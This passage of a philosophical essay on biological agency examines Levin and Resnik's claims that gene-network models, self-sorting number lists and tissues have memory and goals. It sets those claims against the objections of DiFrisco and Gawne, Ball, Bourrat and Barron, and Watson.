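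This account does not contradict Levin's, because a thermostat's dial is also a physical part with a position. But the two accounts suggest different experiments. A network with two stable states can produce either one head or two, whereas a dial can be set to any value in its range, and the same machinery will reach that value. If a researcher could specify an unusual arrangement in advance, such as a third head halfway along the left side, and the worm built it and restored it after injury, "set point" would describe the tissue much better than "switch". The existing results with octanol fall between these two descriptions.

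Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a way to describe what remains in dispute by distinguishing explanations that go step by step through mechanisms from explanations that mention a purpose. A full mechanical explanation of the heart would fill a book, while "the heart is for pumping blood" takes one line and is often enough. The short explanation can be useful and suggest new hypotheses even if the heart has no goal of its own. They consider tissues, like organs, poor candidates for having goals.

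They also warn that such shorthand can mislead. Biologists once believed that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen, and this belief hid how much the workers collectively control her. Talk of what a tissue "wants" could similarly discourage researchers from asking how the tadpole detects a misplaced eye, the part of the mechanism that Levin's account most needs.

Levin and Resnik reply that the complaint "it is only chemistry" applies equally to brains. Nobody thinks that algorithms are unreal because Maxwell's equations describe the currents in a computer, and someone who had only the equations would find it very hard to write a program. They add that researchers discovered the abilities of these tissues by applying ideas from the study of minds, and that knowing the genes and proteins was not enough. This is a good reason to keep using those ideas in the laboratory, but a weaker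 reason to believe that the tissues have goals, because a comparison can lead to a discovery without being literally true.

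## The simplest systems said to learn or pursue goals

A tadpole is so complicated that an undiscovered mechanism could always explain how it corrects its face. Levin and his colleagues have therefore also looked for memory and goals in systems where they know every rule, including published models of gene networks and short programs that sort numbers. These cases are the most likely to make a critic doubt the whole scale, because the systems seem too simple for words like "memory" and "goal".

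### Pavlov's method applied to genes

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that turn one another up or down through the proteins they make. A model of the network represents each gene as a node, with an equation for how the node's level changes given the levels of the others. In *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021) used models in which each gene is either on or off, and predicted several kinds of memory, including one resembling Pavlov's conditioning of dogs. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) extended the work to 35 published models of genes, proteins and other molecules, in which levels vary continuously.

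Pavlov's dog salivated at food, and began to salivate at a bell after Pavlov had repeatedly presented the two together. In the network version, one node represents the food, another the bell, and a third, the response node, the salivation. Before training, stimulating the food node must at least double or halve the response node's average level, and stimulating the bell node must not. The researchers then stimulate both nodes together, typically by holding each at 100 times its normal maximum. If the response node then reacts to the bell node alone, they count this as an associative memory. They try every assignment of nodes to the three roles, which gives 6 combinations in a three-node network and 720 in a ten-node network.

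They also looked for four other kinds of memory:

- In the simplest kind, stimulating the food node changes the response node, which stays changed after the stimulus ends.
- Pairing memory is the same, except that the researchers stimulate the food and bell nodes together.
- In transfer memory, stimulating the food node alone is enough to make the bell node effective.
- Consolidation memory is associative memory that appears only after a delay.

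Of the 35 networks, 31 had some form of memory, though the paper's discussion section gives the number as 35. Three of the four without memory had fewer than four nodes. Thirty networks had the simplest kind of memory. When the researchers retested these after much longer waits, 12 had lost more than half of their memories, and eight had lost all of them.

The study also has a medical aim. Patients can become less responsive to a drug they take repeatedly, and the researchers looked for a similar decline in the models. They stimulated a node six times and required the response to shrink by at least a third each time, so the sixth response was at most 13 per cent of the first. They found such a decline in 27 networks, and in 17 of these, stimulating a different node could stop it. If living cells behave the same way, doctors might restore a drug's effect by giving a second drug at the right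 time, without editing any genes.

### A latch can pass the conditioning test

Animals store what they learn by changing the connections between cells, as *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* explains. In these molecular networks, the connections stay fixed and learning leaves a lasting change in the levels of the molecules. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes the usual mechanism, in which a brief signal switches a circuit between two stable states, as may happen in the two-headed flatworms. Engineers call such a device a latch, and Biswas and colleagues also make this comparison.

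A latch can also produce the Pavlovian result, as in a hypothetical network of four genes called Food, Bell, Latch and Response. Latch turns on when Food and Bell are on together, and then keeps itself on. Response is on whenever Food is on, or whenever Bell and Latch are both on.

| Step | Food | Bell | Latch | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test Food alone | on | off | off | on |
| Test Bell alone | off | on | off | off |
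| Train with both | on | on | on | on |
| Rest | off | off | on | off |
| Test Bell again | off | on | on | on |

The circuit passes the test for associative memory, and two rules predict everything it does. "It has learned that the bell means food" fairly summarises the table, but it predicts nothing that the rules don't. The latch has memory in Biswas and colleagues' functional sense, because past stimulation changes its future behaviour. But memory is different from a goal, and the circuit lacks even a thermostat's feedback loop, since nothing in it acts to keep Response at a particular level.

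Conditioning experiments on animals need a control that separates learning an association from becoming more reactive in general. Researchers trained *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, to avoid a vibration by pairing it with electric shocks. *Molecular circuits for associative learning* points out that they did not rule out that shocks alone would have made the cells avoid vibrations. This effect is transfer memory. If Food alone turned on Latch, pairing Food with Bell would still make Bell effective, so the circuit would pass the associative test even though the pairing had contributed nothing. The test as Biswas and colleagues describe it does not exclude such circuits, but they should not be counted as associative memories.

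Adding random noise to the simulations also raised the count by 20 per cent on average, with the largest rise for associative memory. The researchers suggest that noise helps networks learn. But noise can also switch a latch from one state to the other without any training, and the test would count that as a memory. Running the same networks with noise but no training would show how many of the extra memories come from noise alone.

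### The comparison with random networks

Biswas and colleagues did test whether any network of similar size and shape would do as well. They generated 500 random ten-node networks that matched the biological ones in the number of connections and several other features of the wiring. Most kinds of memory were more common in the biological networks, and the random ones had many more combinations with no memory. This is evidence that the general shape of the wiring is not enough.

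This comparison is weaker evidence that evolution selected for memory, because the biological models and the random networks also use different equations. The biological models follow the rates of particular chemical reactions, whereas the random networks add up inputs from their genes, using random weights from a fixed range. Either difference could affect how often a network has two stable states. A closer control would keep the biological equations and shuffle the connections or the reaction rates.

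The researchers also repeatedly deleted one connection at random and added another. Memory survived this better in the biological networks than in the random ones. This is a sign of robustness, as the researchers say, but it also suggests that the memories don't depend much on the exact wiring that evolution produced. The biological networks did worse when the researchers trained two associative memories at the same time. Only two of them could keep both, compared with about half of the random networks.

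The strongest result is that a stimulus can often control the models, moving them into a lasting new state without any rewiring. This places them to the right of the mechanical clock on the persuadability spectrum, but switching them this way is more like turning a thermostat's dial than training a dog.

### Whether conditioning makes the whole more than its parts

Levin and Resnik argue that some systems have higher levels of organisation that do things their parts do not. Researchers have tried to measure this as causal emergence. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as causally emergent when some feature of the whole predicts the system's future better than any subset of the parts does.

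For example, a machine might switch each of two lamps on or off at random every minute, except that the number of lit lamps must stay odd if it was odd and even if it was even. An observer who knows only whether the left lamp is lit can't predict anything about the next minute, because all four combinations remain equally likely. The same is true of the right lamp. An observer who knows whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even can narrow the next minute to two combinations, so this feature of the pair carries one bit of information about the future that neither lamp carries alone.

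Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025), in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, report that Pavlovian training raises this kind of quantity in gene-network models. (The journal published a correction in February 2026.) The result probably interests Levin because, if training makes a network more integrated, learning might help turn a collection of parts into a single agent.

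The result can't establish that by itself, because the lamps have causal emergence but learn nothing and pursue no goal. If someone switches one lamp by hand, the number of lit lamps changes from odd to even and then stays even, because the machine doesn't correct the change.

Causal emergence is also common. Under a second definition, which *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) reviews, a system has causal emergence when causes have more reliable effects at a larger scale. For example, a bus might stop at any of three bays in a station, so a passenger can predict the station better than the bay. *Consilience in Causation* compared many measures of causation in a model system and found causal emergence with all of them, especially where the small-scale events were noisy. A rise after training therefore needs a comparison with networks that received the same amount of stimulation without any pairing,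 to check whether the association or the stimulation alone caused it.

*AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a follow-up on the same kind of model, erased the trained memories and found that the gain in causal emergence persisted. Training may leave a lasting change in the network beyond the association itself, so a high causal emergence score does not show that the network currently remembers anything.

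### Numbers that sort themselves

Sorting programs are simpler still. Normally one program inspects a whole list and moves the numbers into order. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, gave each number its own copy of a rule instead. They intended the list as a model of a body whose organs have to end up in the right order from head to tail. They adapted three textbook methods:

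- Under the bubble rule, a number changes places with a neighbour whenever the larger of the two is on the left.
- Under the insertion rule, a number moves left past a larger neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- Under the selection rule, each number has a target position, at first the leftmost place. It changes places with the occupant if the occupant is larger, and otherwise shifts its target one place to the right.

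The researchers also broke some of the numbers so that these could not start a move. With one broken number that its neighbours could still push, lists of 100 numbers under the bubble rule ended with no errors in 100 trials. This is resilience in an engineering sense, but it follows directly from the rule, because either member of a pair can start an exchange and a single broken number always has a working neighbour to do so. Errors appeared with two or more broken numbers, which can end up next to each other.

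The more surprising claim is that the lists show delayed gratification, moving away from their goal in order to reach it later. Zhang and colleagues measure progress by "sortedness", the percentage of numbers larger than the number to their left, with the first number always counted as correct. In the list 2 4 1 3, for example, the only possible first move under the bubble rule is to exchange the 4 and the 1, which lowers sortedness from 75% to 50%.

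| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50. The researchers' index of delayed gratification is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall, which is 1 here. But the last column counts all pairs in the wrong order, not just neighbours, and by this measure the list gets closer to its goal at every step. The count always falls because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order doesn't change the order of any other pair.

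The same argument applies to every list under the bubble and insertion rules, with or without broken numbers. These two rules provide the main evidence that the detours are a response to obstacles. Under the bubble rule, the average index rose from 0.24 with no broken numbers to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. Under the insertion rule, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Zhang and colleagues used the comparison to rule out random wandering, and the steady rise does rule it out. But the rise is also consistent with a simpler description, in which broken numbers change the order of the exchanges and sortedness happens to dip more along the new route. If the researchers recalculated the index by counting the pairs in the wrong order, they would find no dips.

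The dog at the fence is different because it really has to get further from its food. The selection rule comes closer to this case, since it can move numbers over long distances. In one of the paper's examples, a 3 cannot enter the third place because a broken number is there, so it takes the fourth. But under the selection rule, there was no clear link between the index and how many numbers were broken.

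Zhang and colleagues stress how little the rules contain, calling them "purely open-loop with no feedback" because they don't check whether a number's moves have helped. The list as a whole does lack a comparator for its overall order. But the rules keep comparing each number with others, and if someone shuffled a half-sorted list, the bubble rule would sort it again. Order is therefore a goal in the control-theory sense. The programmer set this goal, and changing it from ascending to descending order requires new code, so the list belongs beside the clock on the persuadability spectrum.

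### Clusters that nobody programmed

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned different rules to numbers in the same list. None of the rules depends on which rules the other numbers follow. The lists still ended in the right order, but during sorting, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster. The researchers measured this as the share of numbers whose neighbour follows the same rule, which starts at about 0.5 when there are two rules. As a control, they ran lists in which the numbers had two different labels but all followed the same rule.

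| Mixture | Peak share with different rules | Peak share in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The clustering is real but modest. The control shows that 0.5 is the wrong baseline for a peak, because the share fluctuates during a run and its highest value is above average even if the rules make no difference. The smallest gap, 0.04, is about as large as the typical variation between runs, but over 100 runs it is unlikely to be due to chance.

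Zhang and colleagues write that the numbers behave as if they had a strong affinity for their own kind. They also offer a simpler explanation: the rules work at different speeds. The selection rule needs about 1,100 exchanges to sort a list, while the other two need about 2,450 and 2,480. Similarly, when a fast running club races a slow one, the fast runners are mostly together at the front by halfway, whether or not they like one another. Once everyone has reached a numbered seat at the finish, the clubs are mixed again, just as the clusters disappear when the list is in order.

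A further experiment, which helps distinguish the two descriptions, allowed repeated values, so that ten numbers could all be 5s and clusters could survive in a sorted list. Clusters should then survive in every mixture if an affinity for one's own kind causes them, but only where one rule is much faster if differences in speed do. In the mixtures that included the selection rule, the share rose and stayed high, ending at 0.65 with bubble and 0.70 with insertion. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, which are about equally fast, it peaked at 0.63 when the sort was only 13 per cent complete. Differences in speed fit this pattern better, and Zhang and colleagues accept that they may be the explanation.

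They nonetheless suggest that such behaviour can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as a share of 0.69. The rules are evidence against this, because none of them refers to clusters. If someone broke up a cluster in a sorted list by exchanging two 5s that follow different rules, the list would still be in order, so nothing would act to restore the cluster. The clustering is a by-product of sorting, and only the order of the numbers qualifies as a goal.

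The behavioural approach did lead Zhang and colleagues to look for an effect that generations of programming students had missed. It also gave them a prediction that biologists could test. They expect that mixing stem cells from two flatworm species in one body would produce patches of tissue, each with the identity of one species, even without special molecules that make like cells stick together. If the racing explanation is right, this should depend on how much the two kinds of cell differ in speed.

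### A stricter test

A stronger requirement would be that the whole has learned something its parts have not. The evolutionary theorist Richard Watson starts from a similar idea in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), where he asks when a system's agency exceeds the sum of its parts' agency. On his account, the whole is an agent when it forgoes a short-term gain for a larger one later, using knowledge that the whole has acquired.

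A fishing cooperative could meet this standard. Each boat would earn more today by going out, but the cooperative's records and rules keep the boats in harbour during the spawning season because its stocks have collapsed before. The cooperative gives up income now for a later gain, and it learned to do so from its own history. A thermostat does not meet the standard, because it reduces its error whenever it can.

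The sorting lists do not meet the knowledge requirement, because their rules never change and they retain nothing from one run that could help with the next. Under the bubble and insertion rules, a list also forgoes no immediate gain, since each exchange reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues use "delayed gratification" for any dip in sortedness followed by a rise, a much easier condition to meet than Watson's.

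Gene networks do better, because training leaves a change that affects what they do later. It is less clear whether the whole network holds that change. In the four-gene circuit above, a single gene stores it. To see whether the memory in a real network depends on one node or many, an experimenter would have to reset the nodes one at a time.

The conditioning studies also do not test whether a network gives up a short-term gain, because they have no measure of what is good for the cell. In *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier model of learning in gene networks, the stimulus corresponding to food or pain is a stress that matters to the cell, such as heat or a toxic chemical. Biswas and colleagues instead let any node represent food if it changes the response node, and they count a rise or a fall in the response equally. A suitable experiment would train the network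 with a signal that reliably precedes a shortage of something the cell must regulate, such as energy. The evidence for Watson's kind of agency would be much stronger if the trained network responded to the signal by spending energy early and ended up with a smaller shortage, while untrained networks and networks trained without pairing the signal and the shortage did not.

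## The objection that the criterion counts too much as an agent

The sorting lists have a goal in the control-theory sense, and so does a toilet cistern. A float in the cistern shuts the valve when the water reaches a certain height, and opens it again after a flush. Critics think that a definition of agency has gone wrong if it admits the cistern, because a criterion that admits so many systems no longer tells us anything. This is the liberality objection, and it runs as follows:

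1. Whatever holds a variable near a set point has a goal, and is therefore an agent.
2. Thermostats and livers hold variables near set points.
3. A concept that covers thermostats and livers cannot mark what we wanted the word "agent" to mark.
4. The criterion is therefore useless.

Levin and Resnik accept that thermostats are agents. They also need something close to the opening premise, because they define an agent by its capacity to promote goals and write that a goal exists whenever control theory, behavioural science or similar tools allow good prediction and control.

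A critic could reject that premise on the grounds that a thermostat's designers gave it its goal, whereas an organism's goals seem to be its own. But a sheepdog's urge to herd belongs to the dog, even though generations of breeders bred it into the dog on purpose. An experimenter also could not distinguish a factory-made thermostat from an identical one that had formed by chance.

A more promising objection is that agency requires a norm, a standard by which an activity can go well or badly. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, writes that the concept of agency has normative implications. Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, reports that Okasha's concepts of agency between the minimal and the maximal involve a norm. A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze has failed by its owner's standard, but it is hard to see how it has failed by any standard of its own.

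A thermostat clearly regulates temperature, but it is less clear whether the liver regulates its own size. After a surgeon removes part of a liver, the rest grows back to roughly the original size, which suggests that the liver has a set point for size. But a small liver transplanted into a larger person also grows until it suits the new body, which suggests that the set point belongs to the body rather than the liver.

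People disagree most about what the word "agent" should mark. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, in *Biological agency* (2025), treat agency as a psychological concept that applies to humans and possibly to other animals with complex brains, such as primates. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, thinks it may be the key property that distinguishes living matter. A concept that covers thermostats is no use for either purpose. Levin and Resnik want to compare systems, and a property can be useful for comparison even if everything has it. Mass, for example, is useful for comparing planets even though specks of dust have it too.

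### Whether agency explains anything

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticise the view that all organisms pursue goals and determine their own activity in a way that mechanisms and natural selection do not explain. Levin's view is slightly different, since he and Resnik write that every goal-directed activity has a physical mechanism, whether in a person, a tissue or an ant colony. But DiFrisco and Gawne cite Levin among the researchers who encourage a comparison between biological and mental goals, and several of their arguments also apply to his view.

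Their central argument is that two established kinds of explanation leave nothing for agency to explain. Mechanisms explain how an organism does something, and natural selection explains why doing it tends to help the organism survive and reproduce. People can also adopt goals that have nothing to do with survival, such as winning a game, but this takes a kind of psychology that yeast and ferns lack.

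They give the example of a healing wound. A biologist can explain it by clotting, inflammation, cell division and the signals that coordinate them. Adding that the organism has the goal of healing does not help to predict when healing will fail or produce a tumour. This is a fair criticism of explaining healing by "agency" in general, but it is weaker against a hypothesis about a particular set point. Levin and Resnik mention that a salamander regrows exactly as much of a limb as it lost, and a biologist who suspects a set point has a reason to look for the mechanism that measures the missing length.

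DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that behaviour alone does not reveal a goal. If a stem cell dies instead of developing into a specialised cell, an observer could say that it failed to reach its goal of specialising, or that its goal was to die. They therefore want a detectable sign of the goal other than the outcome, and they doubt that anyone can identify one without referring to natural selection. A thermostat has such a sign, because anyone can read its dial before the heater turns on. For tissues, nobody has found an equivalent, such as the place where a tadpole's face might store its set point.

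Another of their conditions is that the agency perspective should sometimes identify different goals from those that natural selection would produce, and presumably make different predictions as a result. The flatworms that keep regrowing two heads nearly meet this condition. Evolution has presumably not favoured worms with a head at each end, so a biologist who inferred the worm's goal from selection would expect it to regrow a head at only one end, while a biologist who thought the treatment had changed a set point would expect two heads.

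DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that the worm's machinery is misfiring. They discuss insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water, and argue that past selection still explains why the behaviour is directed at anything. The same reasoning would explain why worms have machinery for regrowing heads, but not predict how many heads a treated worm regrows. A network with two stable states does predict this, so the worms are evidence against inferring goals from selection alone, but not against explaining goals by mechanisms.

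DiFrisco and Gawne's subtitle describes agency as "a concept without a research program", which is too strong if it covers Levin's work. His laboratory has run experiments for years because of these ideas, and he and Resnik plan more, such as training cells with rewards and punishments and conditioning the body's response to drugs. DiFrisco and Gawne can still ask whether biologists who never thought about goals would have made the same discoveries.

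### Agency as something to be explained

Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a theory that competes with mechanisms and selection, when it is a phenomenon for them to explain. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along, and melting consists of water molecules breaking free of one another, but nobody concludes that either is unreal or that scientists should stop using the words.

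He adds that natural selection explains less about behaviour than it seems to. Foxes have evolved to chase hares, and hares to run away, but this does not tell us whether a particular fox will give chase or which way the hare will turn. That depends on how hungry the fox is, whether it has young to look after, how tired the hare is and what the ground is like. Ball thinks a theory of agency should explain how animals combine such information and settle conflicts between goals. He makes the same point about hunger, which evolved but which physiologists still have to study.

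A chemist can test whether a bacterium photosynthesises, and two physicists who measure the melting point of ice will agree, but Ball's reply contains no such test for agency. Ball defends the concept, yet in *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), his essay on the same dispute, he concedes that a proper theory of agency does not yet exist.

The essay quotes researchers on several sides. DiFrisco tells Ball that the word "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another's intentions, beliefs and freedom, so applying it to simple organisms hints at mental processes they do not have. Okasha suspects that agency is often only "a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different circumstances, which biologists have always recognised. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says they misread it. She regards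 agency as a physical result of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and considers its presence in organisms a testable hypothesis. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell warns against definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents, and his colleague Henry Potter thinks the best way to make agency scientific is to find ways to measure its different dimensions. Levin's two measures, which the essay does not discuss, are attempts to do this.

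In 1944, the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed people a cartoon of two triangles and a circle moving, and most viewers described a drama in which one shape chased or helped another. DiFrisco and Gawne cite this as evidence that people see purposes where there are none. Ball answers that the viewers did detect a real purpose but wrongly attributed it to the shapes, because Heider and Simmel had designed the movements to suggest a story. This is a good answer about the cartoon, but it does not help Levin, because a biologist could make the same mistake by attributing an engineer's purpose to a thermostat.

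Ball's defence of agency does not extend to thermostats. He contrasts genuine agency with "executing instructions in automatic fashion", so a reader could accept his whole reply and still reject Levin's criterion. The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger, who accepts free-living cells as agents because they maintain themselves, attacked Levin's framework in the blog post "Why TAME is lame". Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) describes the post as caustic.

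### Moving a part to see whether it survives

Bourrat and Barron offer a narrower criterion. They ask what would happen if someone isolated an entity and placed it at random elsewhere in its normal environment. If it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time, it is a candidate for having goals. If it could survive only in one particular position within a larger system, any goals belong to the larger system.

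| Entity | What happens after the move | Candidate for having goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | The cell does not copy it unless it is in the right place on the DNA | No |
| Chromosome | The cell can copy it inside the nucleus but not outside | Only within the nucleus |
| DNA that carries the instructions for copying itself | It can still insert new copies into the genome | Yes, within the cell |
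| Single-celled organism | It survives and divides | Yes |
| Long motor neuron | It soon dies without dividing | No |
| Patch of tissue | It usually dies unless it connects to a blood supply | Generally no |
| Organ | It fails unless a surgeon reconnects it | Generally no |
| Honeybee colony | It carries on in its new location, as beekeepers know | Yes |

Whether something meets the criterion depends on its environment. Some pieces of DNA can copy themselves only with proteins made by other such pieces, so they pass when those proteins are present and fail otherwise. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary. They also consider miniature organs grown in a dish, which seem to show that an organ can live on its own. They reply that these organs would die if placed at random in the laboratory instead of in their carefully controlled dish.

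Bourrat and Barron argue that crediting a part with a goal that belongs to the whole is a form of the metonymic fallacy. (Metonymy is calling a thing by the name of something connected with it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy.) By this standard, the tadpole corrects its face, and the facial tissue is only part of the mechanism. Flatworms are an awkward exception because a fragment left in plain water grows into a complete worm, which can then reproduce. Bourrat and Barron mention the unusual success of tissue grafts in flatworms but still consider tissue a poor candidate in general. They could say that a fragment capable of becoming a worm is already an organism, in which case Levin's best evidence would concern the goals of organisms, not tissues.

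Passing the test does not prove that something has a goal. To avoid deciding whether a bacterium, for example, really represents a goal, Bourrat and Barron speak only of candidates. They also consider only survival and reproduction, since other goals depend on the period one looks at. A cheetah can legitimately be described as trying to catch a gazelle this afternoon and trying to raise cubs this year.

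With this restriction, the criterion tests for self-maintenance, which is different from pursuing a goal. A newborn baby left alone in a field would soon die, yet babies reach for things they want. A small fire would pass the test almost anywhere in a dry forest, because it would keep itself going and spread. Bourrat and Barron restrict their account to biology, which excludes fires and thermostats but doesn't explain why fires have no goals.

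A part can also need the whole to exist and still pursue a goal of its own. A company's sales department could not survive alone, but it may pursue its sales target in ways that lose the company money. One could therefore test whether a goal belongs to the part or the whole by looking for cases where their interests conflict. If a tissue kept restoring its usual shape even when a different shape would help the animal, that would be some evidence that the tissue has its own set point.

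### What persistence and plasticity exclude

Levin and Resnik reject the charge that they count everything as an agent, because they require persistence and plasticity, which a thermostat has and a lump of granite lacks. Daniel McShea had already proposed these two properties as marks of goal-directed systems. In that tradition, persistence means returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity means reaching it from different starting points.

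Granite meets both conditions as stated. In a shed at 10 degrees, a block at 30 degrees cools to 10, and a block at 0 degrees warms to 10. If someone heats either block with a blowtorch, it goes back to 10. A room with a thermostat set to 20 degrees differs from the granite in how it responds to a change in the weather. If the temperature outdoors falls from 10 to 0, the granite in the shed also falls to 0, but the room stays at 20 because the heater doubles its output to make up for the doubled difference between indoors and outdoors.

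The granite has no target other than the temperature around it, and it spends no energy to reach one. Levin and Resnik write that agents expend energy to reach their goals, and that a "significant" agent measures its state, compares it with a set point and tries to reduce the error. If they required this of every agent, they would have a much better reason to exclude granite than persistence and plasticity alone do.

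The same requirement deals with two examples that DiFrisco and Gawne use against persistence and plasticity. Animals reliably end up dead from many starting points, and most living things reliably stay near the ground, but nobody thinks that death or the ground is their goal. A control theorist can agree, because an animal that escapes one cause of death does not go looking for another. Even the male antechinus, a small marsupial that dies after a frenzied mating season, lives longer if experimenters keep it from mating. Its death results from its pursuit of mates, and without that pursuit, nothing in the animal works to bring about its death by other means.

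A strict version of Levin's criterion therefore admits fewer systems than its critics fear, but the thermostat and the cistern still qualify. Levin and Resnik could exclude these too with little change to their position. In reply to another objection, they allow that low-level regulation such as homeostasis "might be best explained" without mentioning agency or intelligence, and keeping a room at 20 degrees is regulation of this kind. They would then have to say what tissues have that thermostats lack. Their best answer would probably be competence, since a newt's kidney tubule can reach its normal diameter in more than one way.

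### Grading without a unit or a zero

Levin and Resnik prefer to count the thermostat as an agent, but one with a low degree of agency. They treat goal-directedness as what Wittgenstein called a family-resemblance concept. Games, for example, share various features, but no single feature makes something a game. Levin and Resnik similarly list characteristics of goal-directedness instead of defining it strictly. Including both thermostats and dogs does not make the concept empty if thermostats score far lower.

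A scale can be informative without a unit. The Mohs scale ranks ten minerals by hardness, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, according to which scratches which. The numbers do not measure amounts of hardness, since the step from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9. But anyone who scratches the same samples gets the same order, and a geologist can use the scale to identify a stone.

Neither Levin's measures nor the list of 26 characteristics provides a standard procedure like the scratch test. Counting the characteristics would be a poor substitute, because diversity, ingenuity and novelty all concern using varied means. An agent good at this could get three points for it, but only one for being conscious. Levin and Resnik claim only that the degree of intelligence corresponds "roughly" to the characteristics an agent has. This is enough to rank a dog above a thermostat, which has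 few if any characteristics that the dog lacks, but not to rank a corporation against a crow.

The lack of an agreed zero causes a different problem. DiFrisco and Gawne point out that birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, and that it would be absurd to say those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree. Saying so would not help explain how flight evolved. Ball accepts that some concepts should not be extended to earlier organisms in this way, since it is not useful to call the first single-celled organisms multicellular "in groups of 1". He thinks agency is different because it has workable definitions that do not involve conscious deliberation.

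The example of flight also shows how grading could succeed. Aerodynamic lift comes in degrees, and an engineer can measure it in newtons. A running dinosaur that generates a little lift does not fly, but measuring lift in the ancestors of flying animals helps explain how flight evolved. Levin's measures may relate to agency as lift relates to flight. A thermostat's ability to correct errors could be one of the quantities from which agency develops, even if the thermostat itself is not an agent.

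Grading agency therefore answers the charge of uselessness only where experimenters can agree on how to rank systems. Under Levin's criterion, saying that a system has agency conveys very little, just as saying that an object has mass does. The speaker always has to add how much agency the system has and of what kind.

### From a useful description to a real agent

Levin and Resnik write that if tools developed for brains lead to fruitful research on bacteria, plant roots or gene networks, scientists must consider these systems "bona fide subjects" of behavioural science, though they do not use the phrase "bona fide agents". Taken alone, this claim is modest, since a psychologist can study something without deciding that it has a mind. But by their definitions, a goal exists whenever goal-based tools work well, and an agent is anything that can promote its goals. Success with such tools is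 therefore enough to show that a system able to promote its goals is an agent.

Bourrat and Barron reject this step by separating two questions that Levin and Resnik merge: whether a system is a candidate for having a goal, and whether describing it in terms of a goal is useful. The answers can differ for the same system. Biologists usefully describe a gene as trying to spread copies of itself, even though a gene on its own fails the relocation test. A bacterium passes the test, but biologists can explain how it regulates its genes without mentioning goals.

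Physics provides a clearer counterexample. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat showed that light travelling between two points takes the path that needs the least time. Light travels about 1.33 times faster in air than in water, so the rule correctly predicts that a beam striking a pond at 45 degrees from the vertical will bend to about 32 degrees. "It wants to arrive as soon as possible" is a short and accurate way to remember the rule. But if a card blocks the beam, the light stops there instead of going round. Levin and Resnik would presumably not call the beam an agent, because it lacks persistence. If so, they must agree that describing something in terms of goals can be useful even when it is not an agent.

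A better way to use their evidence is to treat usefulness as a clue. If describing a system by its goals keeps working under many different disturbances, something in the system probably explains this, and an experimenter can look for it. In a thermostat, the explanation is the comparator. In a beam of light, it is the behaviour of waves, which involves no comparison with a target. The usefulness of the description then supports a claim about how the system is built, which further experiments can show to be false.

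Levin and Resnik would object to settling in advance what counts as an agent. They hold that only experiments can reveal a system's abilities, and that scientists should revise their categories as the evidence changes, as biologists did when they reclassified whales from fish to mammals. The example supports them up to a point, because biologists had found that whales breathe air and feed their young on milk. But measurements do not always settle how to classify something. Astronomers knew a good deal about Pluto in 2006 and still had to vote on a definition of "planet" before they could say whether it was one. Experiments can likewise show that a thermostat has a comparator, but not that a comparator is enough for agency.

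### Between a trivial claim and an unsupported one

These difficulties suggest a dilemma for Levin. If he means only that living things contain feedback mechanisms and that talk of goals is sometimes a helpful shorthand, hardly anyone disagrees. DiFrisco and Gawne explain behaviour by feedback, and Bourrat and Barron defend the shorthand. If he means that tissues have goals in the way people do, his experiments do not support him. Bourrat and Barron call his work a prime example of unclear meaning, and they think that parts of his essay with Dennett encourage the stronger reading despite its stated caution. They pair Levin's term "teleophobia" with "teleophilia", the habit of attributing goals to everything.

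They also describe a strong form of teleology, on which some events can be explained only by goals and not, even in principle, by physics and chemistry. Levin and Resnik clearly do not hold this view. Their strongest claim is that the abilities of tissues are simpler forms of the abilities of brains. They point out that ion channels, electrical connections between cells and neurotransmitters are all far older than brains, and that colonies of bacteria already use electrical signals. This makes it less surprising that cells might store and process information, but it does not show that cells have goals like an animal's. A pocket calculator contains the same kinds of transistor as a chess computer and still cannot play chess. The argument also gives no support for attributing goals to thermostats, which share none of this ancestry.

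The claim that seems to matter most to Levin's research lies between the two extremes. It is that methods from behavioural science, such as training a system or rewriting its set points, will often control living tissue better than methods that start from genes and molecules. This claim could easily be false, so it is not trivial, and it does not require tissues to resemble people.

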